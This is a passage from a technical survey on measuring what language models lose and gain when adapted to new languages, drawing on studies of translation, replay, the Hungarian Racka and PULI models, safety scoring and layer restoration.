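Training on translated pairs gave better results than ordinary text on the topic test at every level, but, surprisingly, it almost destroyed the models' translation scores. An evaluator using only the topic test would miss this loss, which happened because the models mixed languages. Asked to translate an English sentence into Chinese, one model produced the Chinese sentence and then continued in Marathi. The training text had consisted of a language's name and a sentence, followed by another language's name and the translation, and the models had apparently learned to keep adding languages.

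Extra text after the first sentence lowers a BLEU score even when that sentence is a good translation, so some of the collapse comes from the model failing to stop. Scoring only the first sentence would show how much translation ability the model kept. The recovery experiments also show a split between tasks, since restoring some layers helps comprehension but hurts translation.

Li and colleagues also report that adding code improved topic classification but slightly reduced the quality of generated text. Their results for Llama 3.1 show this trade-off, with BLEU falling by 0.2 to 1.0 points. For Llama 2 and Viking, however, adding code to ordinary text also improved translation at all three levels, so two of the three models show no trade-off. The code added about 50 million tokens to the other text, so some of its benefit may come from longer training.

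The choice of languages to test matters as much as the choice of tasks, because an average over only the training languages can hide losses in related ones. For every language in the training mix, the researchers picked one or two related languages that were not in it. All 12 versions of Llama 3.1 lost between 4% and 44% of their starting accuracy on topic classification in these related languages. In one run, on ordinary text in Thai, Yoruba, Shona and Wolof with some English and code, average accuracy did not change in the training languages but fell by 37% in the related ones, which included Lao, Igbo and Hausa.

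### Grouping tests by capability

One way to keep gains and losses apart is to group the tests in advance and score each group separately. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do with a good prompt, such as knowledge, reasoning and work in several languages. WILL covers what the model does by default, including when it refuses and how long its answers are. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, for example by keeping to a required format or remembering a commitment from earlier in a conversation. Each result is a percentage change from the starting model.

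They applied this to post-training on legal and medical material, so the results are not evidence about adding a language, but the same method can be used there. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a hard version of MMLU and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but lost 16.4% on the tests in other languages. The first two scores alone would have suggested that nothing was lost.

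Thede and colleagues compared the group scores with a flat average over all benchmarks and found that some models whose average barely changed had lost a good deal in one group. They also found that a single score could not replace the separate ones, because changes in different capabilities were usually weakly correlated. The correlation was below 0.3 in absolute value for two thirds of the pairs of capabilities, and the median was 0.21.

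Grouping still requires judgements about what counts as a loss. Legal and medical training made the Llama and Gemma models much less wordy (legal fine-tuning shortened Llama's answers by 36% on Thede and colleagues' measure). CapTrack records this as forgetting, though a law firm might want shorter answers. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are a matter of preference.

The September 2026 replay study by Thede and colleagues takes the idea further and stops gains in one group from paying for losses in another. It uses four groups: knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. If $a_g$ is the average accuracy in group $g$, forgetting is

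$$F=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4}\max\left(0,\;a_g^{\text{before}}-a_g^{\text{after}}\right)$$

Suppose the four groups change by −6, −2, +5 and +3 points. The average change is zero, but $F$ is $(6+2+0+0)/4=2$ points because it counts gains as zero. The study treats held-out loss the same way, with a separate cap for each source of text.

The cap keeps gains in one group from hiding losses in another, but it does not do this within a group. The multilingual group contains versions of MMLU and Belebele in German, French, Russian, Arabic and other languages. When the researchers train a model on German, any gain on the German tests can offset losses in Russian or Arabic before the cap applies. A study of language adaptation therefore needs to put the added language in its own group.

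The cap also makes noise look like forgetting. If a group's true change is zero and its measured change varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the capped value averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. A standard deviation of one point thus produces about 0.4 points of apparent forgetting. That matters little for a model that lost 10 points, but it could matter for one that lost half a point.

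### What it takes to show a trade-off

If a model gets better at German and worse at reasoning, a different training mix might have produced the same gain with a smaller loss, so this result alone doesn't establish a trade-off. To find out whether there is one, a developer has to train several versions that divide the same training budget differently and plot retention against gain for each. The relevant versions are those that no other version beats on both measures. If more gain always comes with less retention among these versions, there is a trade-off, at least among the methods tried.

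The replay study has enough runs to do this for German with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The researchers tried fixed replay shares, their own selected replay, and merging, which takes a weighted average of the starting model's weights and those of the model trained only on German. Merging needs no further training. Every training run used 12.4 billion tokens.

| Option | Gain: fall in German loss | Fall in test scores, points | Rise in general loss |
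|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 0.371 | 10.8 | 0.420 |
| 17% replay | 0.368 | 5.2 | 0.035 |
| 32% replay | 0.357 | 3.9 | 0.019 |
| 65% replay | 0.297 | 2.9 | 0.007 |
| Selected replay | 0.374 | 6.1 | 0.028 |
| Merge, 80% German-trained weights | 0.355 | 5.1 | 0.292 |
| Merge, 60% | 0.311 | 2.0 | 0.188 |
| Merge, 40% | 0.226 | 0.6 | 0.091 |
| Merge, 20% | 0.120 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

Judged by test scores, three options can be ruled out, because selected replay beats training on German only, 32% replay beats the 80% merge, and the 60% merge beats 65% replay. The other six trade gains in German for test scores at different rates. Moving from selected replay to 32% replay preserves 2.2 more points on the tests and reduces the gain in German by less than 5%. Moving from 32% replay to the 40% merge preserves another 3.3 points but reduces the gain by more than a third.

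Judging retention by general loss instead leaves selected replay, 32% replay and 65% replay as the surviving options, and every merge drops out. A developer who measured retention by loss alone would discard the merges that protect test scores best. The gain in this table is only a fall in loss on German text, so these runs don't show how the options would compare on German tests.

These results also show why comparing only two models is not enough. If the researchers had tested only the starting model and the version trained on German alone, they would have seen a gain of 0.371 and a fall of 10.8 points, and might have concluded that learning German made that fall unavoidable. But the version with 17% replay kept 99% of the gain and avoided more than half of the fall. Testing a second adapted model would not have settled the matter either. If one adapted model is better at German and another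 is better at the old tests, a third may still beat them both. For the same reason, the best results in a table like this show only what the methods in it can achieve, and a new method may do better.

The token budgets have to match because extra training can look like a better mix. The researchers trained a version with 65% replay on twice as many tokens. Its test scores fell by 3.0 points, about the same as with the smaller budget, but its gain in German rose from 0.297 to 0.351. Plotted among the 12.4-billion-token runs, it would make heavy replay seem to reduce German gains much less than it does. Even the matched runs don't use quite the same amount of compute, since selected replay also requires a reference model and a scoring pass over twice as many documents as it trains on. Each run used only one random seed, so gaps as small as the 0.003 between selected replay and German-only training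 are not meaningful. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on patterns that recur across models and on legal text as well as German.

CapTrack plots similar curves for legal post-training, varying the share of post-trained weights in a merge and, separately, the rank of LoRA. In both cases, settings that improved the legal results increased forgetting. But forgetting in these curves is averaged over capabilities, so two models with the same forgetting score could have lost quite different capabilities.

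The Québec study calls its gains in regional expressions "zero-sum" because reading comprehension fell as they rose, but its own replay runs are evidence against this. Across four mixtures of the same size, the score on Québec idioms stayed between 33.3 and 33.9 while reading comprehension rose from 40.8 to 50.1, so the model did not have to give up one skill to keep the other. Reading comprehension did trade off against film-review sentiment, since each increase in replay raised the first score and lowered the second. This may not be a trade-off between two abilities, though, because CroissantLLM may not have been reading the passages at all.

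## Tests of adapted chat and reasoning models

Developers who add a language often start from a post-trained model because they want one that can hold a conversation. Such a model can also lose what it learned in post-training, including how to follow instructions, reason, write code, avoid harmful replies and answer in the user's language. Exam scores barely reflect these losses. Raw web text contains few examples of these behaviors, so continual pretraining does little to maintain habits such as stopping after answering the question.

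To measure this kind of loss, an evaluator needs scores from three models: the base model before post-training, the chat model that served as the starting model, and the adapted model. The share of the benefit of post-training that survives is then

$$R_{\text{post}}=\frac{S_{\text{adapted}}-S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{chat}}-S_{\text{base}}}$$

The ratio is 1 if the adapted model kept the whole benefit of post-training and 0 if it fell back to the base model's level. The ratio has no meaning on a test where post-training made no difference, and such a test can't detect the loss of that benefit either.

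### A Llama 2 chat model trained on Chinese

An early study of this kind reports all three scores. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then gave each model 2,000 sentences from TED talks as prompts, in English and in Chinese, and ran a language detector on the answers. To measure repetition, they counted the four-token sequences in each prompt and answer together:

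$$\text{rep-4}=1-\frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{number of sequences}}$$

They measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests, truthfulness with TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and toxicity with ToxiGen's prompts and standard classifier. They also repeated the training with parts of the network frozen, with LoRA, and with (IA)³, which only rescales some of the network's internal signals. The table shows selected results.

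| Model | Chinese prompts answered in Chinese, % | Repetition, Chinese prompts | Toxic answers, Chinese, % | TruthfulQA, English | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.5 | 0.796 | 24.80 | 39.0 | 46.5 |
| Chat model (starting model) | 1.0 | 0.103 | 0.22 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Full training | 83.5 | 0.552 | 5.74 | 40.2 | 49.1 |
| First ten layers frozen | 89.2 | 0.599 | 7.12 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
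| LoRA | 28.9 | 0.244 | 0.79 | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| LoRA, ten times the learning rate | 90.9 | 0.621 | 7.97 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
| (IA)³ | 1.1 | 0.109 | 0.17 | 44.2 | 47.0 |

The chat model answered nearly every Chinese prompt in English, so a Chinese user would see the rise to 83.5% as an improvement. But the fully trained model repeated itself far more. When asked about Mexico City, it repeated a clause about the city's long history and rich culture several times. By the ratio above, it kept about 78% of post-training's effect on toxicity in Chinese, 35% of the effect on repetition in Chinese, and 21% of the effect on truthfulness in English. On English prompts, toxicity stayed close to zero.

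The MMLU score does not show this damage. Post-training had changed it by only 0.1 points, so the Chinese training had almost no post-training effect to undo on this test, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Li and Lee conclude that the model's knowledge was mostly unaffected while its reliability declined. The score on a Traditional Chinese version of C-Eval rose only from 32.9% to 33.4%, so the training also added little of the knowledge that this exam measures.

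The gentler methods may have led to less repetition only because they produced fewer Chinese answers. Li and Lee's eleven adapted models rank in the same order by their share of Chinese answers and by their repetition. If each model's English answers had the chat model's repetition rate of about 0.10, the Chinese answers had a rate between 0.60 and 0.67 in all nine runs that produced a fair number of them. On this rough estimate, freezing layers or using LoRA changed how often the model answered in Chinese but hardly changed how repetitive those answers were. The estimated rate for Chinese is probably too high, because Llama 2's vocabulary splits many Chinese characters into several tokens, so a four-token sequence may cover only one or two characters.

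### A Hungarian model that looked equal to its starting model

Csibi, Gortka and colleagues (2026), in *Racka*, adapted Qwen3-4B to Hungarian. Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model, so it can write out its working, called a trace, before its final answer. The researchers trained it with rank-64 LoRA on 160 billion tokens, of which 44% were Hungarian and the rest English, German and code. They also replaced 32,000 entries in its vocabulary with Hungarian ones, which cut the tokens per Hungarian word from 3.13 to 1.66. On five tests translated into Hungarian, the adapted model, Racka-4B, averaged 45.4, compared with 45.3 for Qwen3-4B.

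In *Made in Hungary* (September 2026), Osváth, Molnár and colleagues tested both models again on the same five benchmarks. They let the models reason and write their answers, and ran each test five times. Qwen3-4B scored 15.76 points higher than the other model.

| Test in Hungarian, % | Developers: Qwen3-4B | Developers: Racka-4B | Re-test: Qwen3-4B | Re-test: Racka-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 38.4 | 41.0 | 88.1 | 74.3 |
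| HellaSwag (common sense) | 41.0 | 45.1 | 57.4 | 41.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.3 | 53.8 | 71.5 | 54.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.8 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 41.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 63.3 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 64.7 |
| Average | 45.3 | 45.4 | 71.0 | 55.3 |

In the developers' own tests, Racka gained 2.6 to 4.7 points on ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA but lost 10.3 points on school maths, the only test where it wrote out its solution. These gains and losses partly offset each other in the published average, which also counts every test except MMLU twice, once under each of two scoring rules.

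### Which settings changed the verdict

Csibi and colleagues scored the four multiple-choice tests by the probabilities of the answer options, so a reasoning model could not reason before answering. Qwen3-4B got 38.4% on ARC this way and 88.1% when it could work through the question. Scores from this method therefore can't show that a model has lost its ability to reason. The developers also ran each model with and without the chat format and kept whichever gave the better overall result. Racka did better with the chat format and Qwen3-4B did better without it.

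Another suite, OpenHuEval, tests Hungarian facts, proverbs and everyday requests. Its developers deliberately switched reasoning off, partly because the suite's code handled reasoning traces inconsistently. They also wanted models to always pick the most probable next token, for reproducibility, and small reasoning models tend to get stuck in loops under that setting. Osváth and colleagues reply that an evaluator can strip the trace before scoring, sample with the mild randomness that Qwen's documentation recommends, and average several runs.

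The re-test changed several settings at once, so it's impossible to tell from the two sets of scores how much each change mattered. The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from a different suite, HuGME, which Osváth and colleagues ran with reasoning off and on. Higher scores are better throughout.

| HuGME task | Qwen3-4B, off | Qwen3-4B, on | Racka-4B, off | Racka-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
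| MMLU | 37.1 | 70.7 | 42.0 | 34.1 |
| Following the prompt | 70.0 | 74.0 | 39.2 | 32.0 |
| Summarisation | 88.6 | 84.9 | 82.0 | 21.6 |
| Spelling | 94.8 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Grammaticality | 90.6 | 85.6 | 97.6 | 98.4 |

On MMLU, Racka scored 4.9 points higher than its starting model with reasoning off and 36.6 points lower with it on. Reasoning nearly doubled the starting model's score and lowered Racka's. Racka wrote better Hungarian in either mode but was much worse at following instructions.

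Much of the damage to Racka's scores with reasoning on came from answers it never finished. Osváth and colleagues limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning trace, and treated an answer as empty if the trace never ended or the text repeated itself in a loop. On HuGME's MMLU task, Racka left an average of about 997 traces unfinished per run, compared with about 315 for Qwen3-4B. On HuWildBench, the part of OpenHuEval made of real user requests, 1,013 of Racka's 1,154 answers never left the reasoning stage. Racka scored 13.89 there and Qwen3-4B scored 59.90. With reasoning off, the developers had measured 57.17 and 63.03, respectively.

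A user who leaves reasoning on will usually get no answer to such requests. This is a real failure, but it differs from having forgotten how to answer, and the token limit may exaggerate it. Osváth and colleagues could not afford to test limits of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens on a budget of about $676. The example settings in ELTE's *Racka-4B Model Card* allow up to 32,768 new tokens and penalise repeated words. The re-test used the settings recommended for Qwen3, which suit the starting model and include neither. Running Racka under both sets of settings would show how much of the gap depends on them.

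Kirouane and Petrocheilos found an equally large effect of the token limit in their Greek study. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, their starting Qwen model failed to reach a final answer on 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2. A fixed limit also allows fewer words in some languages than in others. In the models they tested, Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. In another run, a default in their software switched reasoning off without warning, and they spent four hours generating mislabeled answers. They noticed only because 1.1% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 24% in an earlier run of the same model.

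### What the Hungarian models lost outside Hungarian

Csibi and colleagues say their mix of languages reduces forgetting, but they published no tests of English, Chinese or code. Osváth and colleagues ran such tests and included two other Hungarian chat models. Yang, Bánfi and colleagues (2025), in *ChatPULI*, had built these by continuing to pretrain the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then fine-tuning them on instructions and conversations. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

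| Test, % | Qwen3-4B → Racka-4B | Llama 3.1 8B → ChatPULI | Qwen2.5 7B → PULI Trio-Q Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (English knowledge) | 82.91 → 59.74 | 68.53 → 65.19 | 75.53 → 73.40 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 77.49 → 58.10 | 52.72 → 46.32 | 79.24 → 75.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.41 → 28.28 | 28.79 → 28.08 | 34.49 → 28.87 |
| GSM8K (English school maths) | 94.27 → 67.82 | 75.25 → 46.37 | 88.58 → 82.59 |
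| IFEval (instructions) | 82.29 → 56.69 | 73.90 → 48.43 | 71.42 → 53.31 |
| HumanEval (code) | 91.95 → 29.88 | 57.80 → 11.95 | 71.22 → 37.68 |

Racka's scores fell sharply on every test. It ended close to the 25% chance level on GPQA-Diamond and kept only a third of its programming score, although 11% of its training text was code. The two PULI models kept 92% and 96% of their margin above chance on English knowledge, but ChatPULI solved about a fifth as many programming problems as its starting model, and PULI Trio-Q Chat about half as many. As with Llama-3-Chinese-8B, testing only on MMLU would have missed these programming losses.

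PULI Trio-Q Chat beat its starting model on four of the five tests translated into Hungarian. Its ARC score rose from 58.90% to 73.68%, but its gain of 0.9 points on TruthfulQA is within the spread between runs. ChatPULI did worse than its starting model on four of the five tests. PULI Trio-Q Chat's score for following prompts in HuGME, which is in Hungarian, rose from 56.2 to 69.4, but its score on IFEval, an English test of instruction following, fell by 18 points.

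Similarly, ELYZA's Japanese model got worse at maths in English, and the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted to Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and two other languages got worse at following instructions in English.

Racka also improved on cultural questions, a gain that neither Hungarian paper reports. On the cultural section of HuGME's *Benchmark Results*, a public leaderboard, Racka scored 36.05 and Qwen3-4B scored 19.42. Racka was ahead in 15 of the 16 topics, including nature, food and television, and tied in the other. It also beat the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 31.39. The leaderboard doesn't list the test settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the translated exams cover very little cultural knowledge.

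Osváth and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning Hungarian and keeping old abilities in all three adaptations. But they tested only single finished models, and Racka's results on the translated tests with reasoning on show only a loss.

### Why the re-test can't locate the cause

Osváth and colleagues list three possible causes of Racka's decline: the limits of LoRA, the mix of training text, and the lack of any post-training after the Hungarian stage. The change of vocabulary may also have contributed. Most of the entries that Csibi and colleagues removed were rare tokens in non-Latin scripts, which could make Chinese text harder for the model to handle, and their training mix contained no Chinese to make up for this. The removed tokens and the lack of Chinese training text could both have lowered the C-Eval score. They can't explain the similar fall on English MMLU-Redux, although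 English words now take 23% more tokens than before.

All of these changed together in one run. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train several versions of Racka that each differ in one respect, for example one that keeps the old vocabulary and another that adds instruction training at the end. Comparing Racka with the PULI models can't separate the effects, because their starting models, training text and vocabularies also differ.

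The PULI models do allow a look at the separate stages, because Osváth and colleagues tested them both before and after the final fine-tuning.

| HuGME task | Starting model | After continual pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 version | 48.52 | 4.67 | 59.55 |
| Following the prompt, Qwen2.5 version | 56.20 | 2.60 | 69.40 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 version | 34.19 | 19.84 | 43.46 |
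| Following the prompt, Llama 3.1 version | 55.80 | 38.20 | 64.00 |

A score of 4.67% is far below the 25% that random guessing would earn on a four-option test, so the Qwen2.5 version had mostly stopped giving answers in a form that the scorer could read. HuGME contains no programming tasks, so its scores don't show that the finished model still solved only about half as many of those as its starting model.

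Three of the re-test's four authors also worked on ChatPULI, and their institute runs HuGME, so they had an interest in how a rival model performed. However, their results are unfavourable to ChatPULI too, and they criticise its developers for including 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a Hungarian benchmark, in the fine-tuning data.

Racka's developers had described its limits before the re-test appeared. *RACKA* (2026), a poster from January, says the model kept its reasoning and chat modes "in part" from Qwen3-4B. ELTE NLP's *Racka 4B MLX 6bit*, a card for a compressed version, describes chat and English reasoning as preserved, but it also warns that the model is not meant for general chat and still lacks the fine-tuning and alignment steps that a highly capable model needs. The HuWildBench result fits the poster's claim of partial retention better than the card's claim that these abilities were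 preserved.

### Safety scores and empty answers

Safety scores are hard to interpret when a model often fails to answer. HuGME's bias test uses another language model to extract the opinions in an answer and then check each one for bias. An answer without opinions has nothing to flag, so the evaluators instruct every tested model to begin with a phrase such as "I think". The toxicity and faithfulness scores have a similar weakness because an irrelevant answer is rarely toxic and rarely contradicts the source text.

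After continual pretraining and before fine-tuning, the PULI Trio-Q model scored 0.00 on summarisation and 1.20 on answer relevance, but 98.80 on toxicity and 99.50 on faithfulness, where higher is better. The toxicity and faithfulness scores were high even after Osváth and colleagues filtered out empty and repetitive answers, because off-topic answers remained.

How an evaluator treats empty answers can push the score in either direction. If a share $e$ of the answers is empty and a share $h$ of the others is harmless, the score is

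$$S_{\text{credit}}=e+(1-e)h \qquad\text{or}\qquad S_{\text{fail}}=(1-e)h$$

depending on whether an empty answer counts as harmless or as a failure. With 90% of the answers empty and 90% of the rest harmless, the two rules give 99% and 9%. Racka's toxicity score was 97 on the public leaderboard, 60.6 in the re-test with reasoning off and 9.0 with it on. The last figure probably reflects unfinished answers, and it would be a mistake to read it as saying that 91% of Racka's answers were toxic. Evaluators can avoid the confusion by reporting $e$ and $h$ separately.

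These tests also cover only part of safe behaviour. Neither Li and Lee nor Osváth and colleagues checked whether an adapted model still refuses harmful requests in English or in the added language. Racka's developers warn in both model cards that it "has not been aligned and is unsafe for use with end-users". This warning is consistent with the toxicity results but is not a measurement.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The "alignment tax" in the title means a loss of general ability, which they measured with CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension test. They did not test refusals or toxicity.

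Their comparison is between ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce reference answers word for word, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for getting the meaning right. After a short round of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the model writes eight candidate answers to each prompt. A separate network turns each candidate $y$ and the reference answer $y^*$ into vectors, and the reward grows with their similarity $s$ above a threshold $\tau$:

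$$R = 1.5\cdot\max\!\left(0,\frac{s(y,y^*)-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)+R_{\text{lang}}$$

$R_{\text{lang}}$ is 1 if the answer stays in one language and 0 if it mixes them. Training then favours candidates that score better than the others in their group.

| Translation task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Translation quality, BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.601 | 0.452 |
| Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.828 | 0.716 |
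| CMRC average | 41.82 | 46.97 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning scored about five points higher on Chinese reading than the fine-tuned model, but it was much worse at translating. It may have forgotten less because it learned less. Stopping the fine-tuned model's training once its translation scores matched the other model's would have tested this. The published comparison also omits the unadapted model's CMRC score, so it doesn't support the claim of near-zero forgetting. On the headline task, Chinese reading was almost equal under the two methods, with CMRC averages of 44.20 and 45.10.

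### The language a model reasons in

Accuracy can also miss a gain. A Greek user may want to check how a model reached its answer, and can't do so if the model reasons in a language that the user doesn't read. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured the language of the traces. They removed code and mathematical notation from each one and computed the share of Greek letters among the rest:

$$g=\frac{\text{Greek letters}}{\text{Greek letters}+\text{Latin letters}}$$

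They counted a trace as Greek if $g$ was at least 0.9. Before fine-tuning, none of Qwen's 1,000 traces on Greek questions qualified. The typical trace was a mixture built around English sentences, with a median $g$ of 0.33. After supervised fine-tuning on Greek problems paired with their English originals, the four released models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of Greek questions. The adapted models they tested on English questions reasoned in English every time.

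This gain did not show up in accuracy. On 5,156 Greek questions, the adapted Qwen model scored 73.7 and its starting model 80.6, but this 6.9-point drop is smaller than the 7.7-point spread between three identical training runs. The language of the traces was the same in all three runs. The models' Greek also improved on the paper's small grammar test, which was judged by a language model. One Nemotron model went from 13 correct answers out of 58 to 27 out of 57, while Qwen, which was already good, went from 41 to 42 out of 58. Continual pretraining on raw Greek text might not produce the same effects.

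The new habit also made the reasoning language harder to control. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, the starting Qwen model always did so, but a version trained only on Greek traces never did in 1,000 attempts. Training on matched pairs brought the rate back to 44.8% for Qwen and 62.5% for OpenAI's Gpt-OSS, but both Nemotron models stayed at zero. All four followed the opposite instruction, to reason in Greek about an English question, between 84% and 93% of the time. Checking only which language the models used by default would have shown no difference between them.

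## Experiments that try to recover lost abilities

A score can fall because new training has overwritten the weights that held an ability, and the developer then has to teach the ability again. A score can also fall while the weights still hold the ability, because the model now favours a different answer format, language or kind of text. A small fix may then be enough, as it seems to have been for the Hungarian PULI models, whose scores collapsed after continual pretraining and recovered after instruction training.

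A model that scores worse on a test after training on new languages may have lost the ability being tested, or it may still have the ability but fail to use it. To find out which, researchers change something about the adapted model or its prompt and test it again. If the score recovers and the change couldn't itself have supplied the ability, the model still had it.

### Changing only the prompt

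Changing the prompt does not change a model's weights, so an ability that returns with a new prompt must have survived training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning mostly shifts which task a model infers from a prompt, favouring the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Those data are mostly English, so a prompt in another language resembles them less and may bring back the earlier behaviour. Translating prompts did recover some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction training had suppressed.

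A score that stays low in the new language proves much less. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in English. The model clearly held the facts, since it scored 93 on questions about them in English, but it scored 10 to 15 on questions in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. Letting a model answer in the language in which it had learned a fact often helped.

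### Forgetting that reverses

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, retrained a small model but kept the test answers out of the retraining data. They had first pretrained the model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

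To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained after 150 steps of the new training, and 96% when retrained at the end of it. The researchers call this apparent loss of facts spurious forgetting and attribute it to the model losing "task alignment", the skill of applying stored knowledge to a particular kind of question.

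Their safety example is weaker evidence. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that made it fully obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But ten refusals might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse, so the recovery doesn't show that the original training survived.

In one case a model partly recovered old facts without being retrained on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. The answers for each group came from a separate half of the answer lists. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from the second group's half. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned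 as the same training continued, and later declined slowly.

To explain this, they followed the vector $h_a$ that represents each old fact $a$ just before the model chooses an answer, and split its change since the start of the new training into two parts:

$$h_a(t)-h_a(0)=\Delta\bar h(t)+\varepsilon_a(t)$$

The first part, $\Delta\bar h$, is the average change over all old facts of the same type, and $\varepsilon_a$ is what remains for the individual fact. Early on, every new example pushes the model towards the same half of the answers. This moves all the vectors together, so answers in the other half become less likely even though the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. The network also rescales each vector to a fixed length, so a large shared part shrinks the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared change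 interferes with them and training reduces it. The individual changes keep growing and cause the slow, lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

One experiment tested OLMo 2 1B on facts it already knew. When the model was trained on facts about invented people, with answers chosen at random, its recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When it was trained on real products and their manufacturers, recall did not recover. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. One shared direction could hardly store so many separate facts, so most of them must have survived elsewhere in the weights.

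Both studies concern facts, and neither trained a model on a new language. The Copain scores of the model trained only on Basque also collapsed and partly recovered, but Elhady and colleagues did not test whether a shared shift was the cause.

### Restoring old layers

Ahuja and Blevins looked for the part of the network where the damage arose. They trained Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages from five groups: Slavic, Germanic, Indic, Austronesian and Romance. Reading comprehension on Belebele fell from 69.9% to 60.2%, while the average translation score rose from 33.3 to 53.7 chrF. They then took a group of layers $G$ and moved its weights back towards their old values:

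$$\theta_G(\alpha)=\theta_G^{\text{start}}+\alpha\left(\theta_G^{\text{adapted}}-\theta_G^{\text{start}}\right)$$

The group keeps its new weights at $\alpha=1$ and returns to its old ones at $\alpha=0$, while all other layers stay adapted. Ahuja and Blevins first tested the first 9 layers, the middle 19 and the last 6 this way. Restoring the middle group improved reading the most, by 7.7 points. They then restored six layers at a time to narrow down where restoring helped. The table numbers the layers from 0 and gives changes relative to the adapted model.

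| Layers restored | Reading comprehension, points | Translation, chrF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24 to 29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28 to 33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered about three fifths of the lost reading score, leaving the model 3.8 points below the starting model. It also made translation worse, nearly all of it in translation into English, which lost 6.4 chrF on average, while translation out of English lost 0.5. Restoring layers 27 to 32 barely affected reading but badly damaged translation in both directions. A developer who chose which layers to restore using only Belebele would have missed both translation losses.

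The next table compares the starting model, the adapted model and the version with layers 10 to 15 restored. It includes 22 related languages, such as Polish, Swedish and Urdu, that were not in the new training text. Their perplexities are averages over the five groups.

| Measure | Starting model | Adapted model | Layers 10 to 15 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, training languages, % | 69.9 | 60.2 | 66.1 |
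| Reading, English, % | 81.3 | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| Reading, related languages, % | 65.2 | 53.0 | 58.2 |
| Perplexity, training languages | 10.19 | 7.20 | 7.55 |
| Perplexity, English | 11.91 | 11.51 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, related languages | 9.37 | 14.55 | 14.53 |

English made up about 3% of the training text. Perplexity on English improved slightly while the English reading score fell by 13.9 points, so tracking loss on English text would not have revealed the decline. In the related languages, restoring the layers recovered 5.2 points of reading but did not lower the raised perplexity. That reading gain also matters because Ahuja and Blevins had chosen the layers by their effect on Belebele in the training languages, which could have inflated the 5.9-point figure.

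By their account, for the related languages the model forgot reading comprehension and gained translation in only one direction. Translation into English rose from 31.8 to 51.3 chrF, while translation out of English rose only from 34.4 to 34.6. Part of the gain into English may come from better output formatting. Models usually translate better into English than out of it, but the starting model did the reverse, which suggests that it often gave its translation in a form the scorer couldn't use.

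Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model on each language group. With layers 10 to 15 frozen during this training, the models scored 71.1% on reading in the training languages, slightly above the starting model. In the related languages, they scored 63.6%, better than with ordinary training (62.6%) but below the starting model. The Austronesian model returned no text for 38.9% of translations. Restoring its layers 27 to 32 cut that share to 7.0% and raised its translation score from 29.7 to 40.3, but its perplexity on the training languages rose from 6.75 to 7.95.

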